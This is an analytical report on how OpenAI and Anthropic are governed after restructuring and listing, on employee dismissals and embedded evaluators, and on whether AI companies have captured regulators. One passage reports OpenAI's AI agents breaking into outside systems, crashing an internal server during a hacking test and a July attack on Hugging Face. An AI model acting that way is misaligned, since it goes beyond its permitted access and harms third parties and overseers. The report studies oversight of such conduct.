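Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges about slowing down unsettled some startups that buy their models. A startup that has planned its product around next year's model has good reason to worry if that model may be late. According to Mills, the leading developers must also keep customers from moving to open models, which can be cheaper and which some consider safer.

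These reactions are consistent if customers reward the kinds of safety that benefit them. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or delete its files. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon, and it loses a little whenever the filter blocks a harmless question. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including a careless rival's customers. Companies can therefore compete to improve reliability and privacy while protection against catastrophes depends on regulation or voluntary action.

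Legal liability could narrow the gap by making companies pay for harm to people who are not their customers. OpenAI's support in April 2026 for limits on such lawsuits is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that the market will reward caution.

Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models, which began on November 30, will test the thesis more directly than the app downloads did. If business customers stay while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, Anthropic will have lost less business by pausing than the critics expect, but if they leave, the next company that considers a pause will know how much business it could lose.

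## Corporate structures meant to protect the mission from investors

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. If shareholders dislike the results, they can vote the directors out, sue them for breaching their duties, or sell to a buyer who will replace them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought directors in this position would struggle to put safety ahead of profit, so they changed who chooses the directors and what the directors must consider.

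### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to its charitable purpose of developing AI for the public benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. Donors cannot sue to enforce them under Delaware law.

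In 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could offer investors and employees a share of future profits. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also kept the rights to any artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

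The cap was too high to discourage the ordinary pursuit of profit, and was better suited to sharing out an enormous fortune if OpenAI ever made one. Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion, and 100 times that is $1.3 trillion, more than all of OpenAI was worth in November 2026.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board.

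Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft promised jobs to all of them and played a central part in negotiating his return. He was back within five days, without a lawsuit or a shareholder vote, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Their replacements came mainly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

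### What the foundation kept in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the profit cap. It had argued that donations and capped investments could not pay for the AI it wanted to build. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, not through the size of this stake.

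The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan, so OpenAI negotiated with both. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to:

- Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
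- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

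The duty to consider only the mission is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the mission against other interests. But the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", so directors could disagree about whether they may consider profit when deciding, for example, how quickly to train the next model.

The mission is supposed to benefit humanity, but the memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it. Disputes between OpenAI and the attorney general go to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general can hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review major changes to the company. How well the conditions work will therefore depend on how much effort the attorney general puts into enforcing them.

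### Two boards with almost the same members

The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but almost all of its directors are also directors of the company. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, found only one exception among the directors it reviewed, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI had recently appointed two directors to both boards, and each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

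OpenAI promised California that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director would serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition.

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable, and he said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported that he was joining as OpenAI faced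 scrutiny over AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems.

In his statement, Christiano mentions only the foundation's board. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment gave OpenAI the second separate director it had promised, about seven weeks before the deadline. Most of the foundation's directors, who supervise the company, would still sit on the company's board as well.

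Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since provided some evidence in his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and that the company had not resisted. Other releases were late because the committee had asked for more information. The cost of these delays to OpenAI is hard to judge, because Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee had asked for them.

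The events before the July attack on Hugging Face also raise doubt about whether the safety committee's part-time members hear about problems in time to use their power to halt a release. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff for supervising the company, although it had hired people to give away money.

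### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law allows them to put safety first but does little to make them, because courts generally defer to the directors of a public benefit corporation on how to weigh these interests, and only shareholders can sue over it. Under Delaware law, those shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When Anthropic was worth $965 billion, 2% was about $19 billion, so the listing let far more shareholders sue. But most investors are more likely to complain about lost profit than about lax safety.

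In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees and holds a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that these shares let the trustees choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain important decisions. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust can elect and remove a majority of it.

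The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* criticizes this arrangement because shareholders might sue a trustee who harmed the business but would be unlikely to sue one who allowed a dangerous and profitable strategy.

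Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the company's pre-listing charter, seems to contradict this, concluding that Anthropic cannot take power from the trust while the trust keeps its special shares. Both may be right if the failsafe is in the separate trust agreement, which was not public when *Amoral Drift* appeared.

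The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This may have been proper, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The four trustees in October, none of whom had made a career in AI safety, were Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a global health organization and a national security think tank.

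### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
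| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

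The founders have promised to give away 80% of their financial stake, which would not reduce their voting power. They would then gain less from a higher share price and lose less money if they ran the company badly.

However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust therefore protects the mission better against outside investors than against the people who work at Anthropic. Employees who care about safety might use this power to correct bad trustees, but most employees would also benefit from a higher share price.

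Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the prospectus discussed these risks too briefly and played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model, so the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do.

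Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, by contrast, object that OpenAI and Anthropic take investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they say the only precedent they found was at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They believe that experiment failed, hurting investors and achieving the opposite of its mission. A single case from an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, but the objection applies to anyone with this much power, since guardians can be wrong about what the mission requires.

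Other frontier developers have weaker protections or none. Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares, but he has no legal duty to put a public mission ahead of profit. DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC found that it had given up that status by May 2024.

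### The theory of amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term *amoral drift* in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social aims. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike pollution but accept the money, knowing that one person's shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore start polluting before a bid is made, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales think many directors would pollute even without the threat of a bid, because those directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize profit.

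OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this danger by taking power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Startups cannot afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power entirely in cash, so they pay them partly in shares. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving, regardless of who elects its directors.

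The events of November 2023 fit this argument well in one respect. OpenAI's board had full legal control but lost the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal within days to the company's employees and Microsoft. Employees stood to lose money, since some investors were considering valuing their shares at zero after the dismissal. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

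It is less clear that the board lost because it put safety ahead of profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said they wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Employees may also have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because the board explained its decision badly. The chapter describes its own account of the crisis as speculation.

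The crisis is therefore strong evidence that legal control can fail when a company's staff and main supplier are ready to leave, but weaker evidence that they acted for money. OpenAI later abolished the profit cap, as the theory predicts. The safety committee's two delays and the training pause of August 2026 suggest that the drift is incomplete.

*Amoral Drift* appeared before Anthropic went public. The founders' votes and the trust now make the hostile takeover that Hart and Zingales described almost impossible. But employees own shares whose price changes every day, and Anthropic still depends on big technology companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google has no vote at Anthropic, but needing that money gives Anthropic good reason to meet the targets.

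The chapter considers paying employees in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety fairly, though, and a danger might appear long after employees have earned their shares, which usually takes three years. The chapter also considers low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would reduce the value of everyone else's, but the plan would need many investors willing to accept a low return. The chapter concludes that if people consider AI a serious threat, they should not leave the solution to private companies.

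### Employees who raise concerns

Directors and trustees depend on employees to tell them about problems, so agreements that silence employees also weaken their oversight of the company. In an extreme case, OpenAI threatened to take back the shares of departing employees who criticized it, a threat it withdrew in May 2024. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied such terms to shares that employees had already earned.

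On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

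Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules protected. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safer to say nothing. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

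### Evaluators inside the companies

Six days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

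OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements address a weakness of the earlier system, in which outsiders mostly saw what a company chose to send them. An evaluator who works inside the company can notice a problem that nobody thought to report. Such an evaluator might have helped at OpenAI in June, when staff saw suspicious activity and let the test continue.

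METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and can only publish what it finds or try to persuade the company. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on AI safety, would give outside verifiers a firmer position by requiring the largest developers to hire them.

The power to redact also matters more than the word "narrow" suggests, as Anthropic showed when it heavily redacted METR's assessment of its research that autumn.

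## Whether regulatory capture by AI companies is documented

People accuse AI companies of regulatory capture for opposite reasons. In 2023 critics said OpenAI wanted licenses that would keep rivals out of the market. By 2026 the more common complaint was that the companies were preventing governments from regulating them at all. Either could be capture, but only if the companies changed what a government did in a way that left the public worse off.

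### What counts as capture

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) gives the term two meanings. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests influence what the state does. That would cover nearly every successful lobbying campaign, including one that improved a bill. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. This hardly fits AI, because frontier developers compete with each other and the United States has no agency whose main job is to regulate them.

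Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offered a definition that suits AI better. In their view, capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who claims that this has happened should show three things:

1. What the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could prove them wrong.
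2. That policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. That the industry meant to cause the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a law tells an agency to protect the public from dangerous AI models. The agency first plans to require tests every six months, but settles on every two years after companies lobby for the longer interval. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the longer interval leaves people less safe, and that the agency chose it because of the companies rather than because its own engineers thought frequent tests were useless.

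The public interest is the hardest part to define. A ProMarket essay suggests looking for it in the laws a legislature has passed. Capture then means special interests have moved policy away from the law's purpose. This works well where there is a law to compare with, as in the European Union. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so critics there have to argue about what the public needs.

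Lobbying by itself is only an attempt at capture. Officials may also agree with companies without being captured, since a minister may sincerely believe that strict rules would drive investment abroad. A benefit to industry does not prove capture either, because almost any policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed", and they therefore reject Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects.

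One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come around to the railroads' point of view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one person with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did, although people have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator.

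Capture can also remove rules instead of adding barriers to entry. Carpenter calls it *corrosive capture* when companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. The usual remedy for anticompetitive capture is to abolish the rule, but abolishing a rule that an industry has weakened would give the industry more of what it wanted.

The degree of capture also matters. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under *weak capture*, the industry has made the regulation less useful, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Dickinson argues for passing fewer laws on new technologies, partly because organized companies tend to shape them. Carpenter and Moss object to moving so quickly from capture to deregulation, since a weakly captured rule may need to be repaired rather than repealed.

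Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is strict, and they accept that it may miss real cases. Companies rarely publish their reasons for lobbying, so a critic may be right about capture but unable to prove it. Carpenter and Moss think people far more often make the mistake of seeing capture where there is none.

### What the experts feared

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with American and European experts on AI policy from government, universities and civil society. The study excluded anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

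They also worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers irrelevant in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might also try to influence an AI regulator, because AI threatens their income.

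Wei and colleagues asked in 17 interviews how the industry influenced policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of them. For example, a company may tell officials that any regulation would help China win an arms race, or steer a discussion toward technical details that outsiders cannot follow. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence over academics, often through research funding, came up in 10, and control over information, such as refusing to say what data a model was trained on, came up in 9.

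Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings, which leave few public records. But the figures count interviews, not acts of influence, and Wei and colleagues had shown each expert a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before California or New York had AI safety laws. The answers show which forms of influence the experts considered important in early 2024, but not whether that influence changed any policy.

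The interviews also show how hard it is to agree on what is in the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all the experts mentioned preventing harm, but some also mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. Someone who cares mainly about innovation might therefore find a rule sensible even if it looks like the result of capture to someone more concerned with preventing harm.

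### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

The researchers chose 25 of the articles at random from a collection that they and other experts had made while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Reuters had not chosen its stories to illustrate capture, so these 75 are better evidence of how often such conduct appears in ordinary news.

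Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the articles. Lobbying could still have been common even though it rarely appeared in the Reuters articles, because companies lobby mostly in private and a news agency may not consider it worth reporting.

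Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This was a reasonable way to settle the labels, but another team could easily arrive at a different total.

The more serious problem is that Birhane and colleagues counted conduct that is not necessarily capture. One of their most common categories was evasion of the law, such as disregard for copyright or privacy rules. Their list of mechanisms also included exaggerating what AI can do. Such conduct may harm the public, but a company that breaks a law has not necessarily changed the law or how officials enforce it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the violation would count as capture only if the company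 had also persuaded officials to ignore it.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not show that any of the mechanisms affected regulation, so the 249 instances cannot be counted as 249 cases of capture. The study is useful as a record of the arguments that accompany the mechanisms. The most frequent, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. In eight articles that included an appeal to competitiveness, officials had also adopted the industry's framing. This is evidence that officials agreed with the industry, which could result from persuasion by companies or from officials' own hopes for economic growth.

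### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. A well-funded industry might exploit this through *information capture*, submitting so much technical material that officials depend on it and critics cannot keep up.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information). After removing duplicates, mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

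Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. For a comment of typical length, the researchers' statistical model predicts about four citations from a business and more than nine from a university or a civil society group. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the businesses did.

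Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for regulatory capture through public comments alone. Their study is some of the best evidence against this theory, because a prediction based on it turned out to be wrong. They add that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

The study grouped together businesses of all kinds, so a handful of frontier developers could behave differently from the average. It also measured what people sent to agencies but not what the agencies did with it. Many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule, so their comments could not be compared with an outcome. A company with good access to officials may not need to cite much in public.

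Earlier studies of federal rules differ on how much comments matter. Some found that businesses had more influence than other commenters. But Alexander Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarize, examined 854 rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-funded groups only to reject them. Love thinks agencies do this to protect their decisions in court.

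### Safety and evidence as arguments against rules

Companies can also use their own safety work to influence regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, describes two ways. A company may use a protective technology to avoid an existing law, for instance by training a model on artificial data and arguing that privacy rules do not apply because the data describe no real person. Or it may use its own safety tests and policies to draw officials' attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls.

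Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same concern about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments. California's SB 53 suggests they were right that companies' commitments influence regulation, since the law made the industry's own practice a legal requirement.

Whether this was capture depends on what California would have done without the companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks helped companies escape a stricter law if the state would otherwise have passed one, but if it would have passed no law, they gave legislators something they could realistically require. Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier makes the second possibility more likely, though companies had also lobbied for that veto. Yew and Judge explain how safety work can serve a company's political interests, but they do not show how much it changed any particular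 law.

Appeals to evidence can have a similar effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with earlier demands for more proof about tobacco and climate change, which delayed regulation for years. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence. One prominent academic article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies.

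Demanding evidence is often reasonable, and undisclosed ties do not make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get it. Companies that oppose disclosure because the danger is unproven can withhold the evidence they ask for.

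### Lobbying and jobs

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Their reports give these approximate annual totals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly eleven times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. Meta spent more than eight times as much as either in 2025, but its total also covers lobbying on subjects such as privacy and children's safety online. These totals leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed most AI laws.

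Spending figures also do not show what a company asked for. Anthropic's spending rose fastest in 2025, the year it opposed a ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, while Meta was asking for federal preemption. Someone who measured capture by spending alone would treat the two campaigns as the same kind of evidence.

Industry also has far more lobbyists than its critics. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of AI lobbyists in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and 85% of them worked for industry that year. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. This gives companies more chances to make their case. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

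Moves between government and industry, known as the *revolving door*, can give companies another advantage. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped the company. In the United States, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

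Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent revolving-door cases in the 100 articles they analyzed, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official still owned part of a company while in office. These are clear conflicts of interest, but the ten cases are not a count of all moves between government and industry, and no official total for AI exists.

People also move between government and companies with very different policies. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes most AI regulation, to become a White House adviser on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of them have worked in the industry. To show capture, a critic would have to connect a person's past or future employer to a decision the person influenced.

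Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a murder inquiry in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son. The argument is a good reason to investigate the son, but it is not enough to convict him.

### Money in elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helped found, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Andreessen Horowitz is another of its main backers. The PAC supports a single national AI policy and opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. Meta set up its own super PACs.

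Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026, is on the other side. The former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run it. It is a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs that support candidates from each party.

In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future openly opposed him over that bill, which is unusually good evidence of its intent. A super PAC linked to Public First Action spent money to support Bores.

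One seat out of 435 would be unlikely to decide a vote in the House. A campaign like this would have more effect if it frightened other legislators into dropping their bills. The economists Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella studied this kind of influence and called it "capture by threat". The best evidence for it would be bills that legislators withdrew or weakened after such a threat.

So far the threat does not seem to have stopped AI legislation. After Leading the Future chose its target, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, and California's legislature passed four more AI bills. Legislators may still have written milder bills than they wanted to, which is much harder to observe.

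The AI industry is also divided. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future fund groups that support opposite policies, so a legislator who angers one group may get help from the other. But AI companies and their investors supply much of the money on both sides, and people who want rules that both groups dislike have no comparable source of support.

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considered burdensome. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it thought most harmful. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. Trump also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave some subjects,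 such as child safety, to the states.

Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as a ban on state AI regulation. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remained in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

If Congress's decisions define the public interest, the order went against it. The Senate had almost unanimously removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in July of that year, and congressional leaders had left another out of the annual defense bill in December. Supporters of the order would define the public interest differently, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, help China and burden startups most. That argument would be stronger if the order had come with federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

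Federal policy moved toward the industry's interests, though more in intention than in practice. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for federal action against state laws in March 2025, and the administration gave them much of what they wanted. But New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws.

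AI companies had asked for the order, and the administration included people with close ties to the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, was one of the order's main supporters. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with links to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest.

But Trump had promised to deregulate AI before he took office, and he revoked Biden's AI order within hours of his inauguration. He might have acted against state laws without any request from the companies. Proof of capture would require something like a company-written draft of his order on state laws, or evidence that the White House changed its position after hearing from a company.

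The order is therefore a plausible case of corrosive capture, with good evidence that companies wanted the policy and weaker evidence that they caused it. Not every company wanted it, as Anthropic had opposed banning state laws without replacing them.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers from such models. The Act does not describe in detail how to do this, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. A company can show that it is obeying the law by following the code.

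This case is easier to test than the American order because the Act states a public interest. Its definition of systemic risk mentions harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Three public drafts also preceded the final version of July 2025, so anyone can see what changed.

The code's third draft, published in March 2025, drew particular criticism because it moved several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to a list of risks that companies did not have to assess. Birhane and colleagues repeat the complaint that the drafters diluted the code at every stage until human rights protections became optional.

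The final version partly reversed this. Companies that sign the safety chapter must consider whether their models could pose systemic risks to fundamental rights. But the chapter names only four dangers they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

There is good evidence that companies tried to weaken the code. Developers had their own workshops with the experts writing it, while civil society groups did not. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, saw this as privileged access. But the developers would have to follow the code, so the experts had a practical reason to consult them separately.

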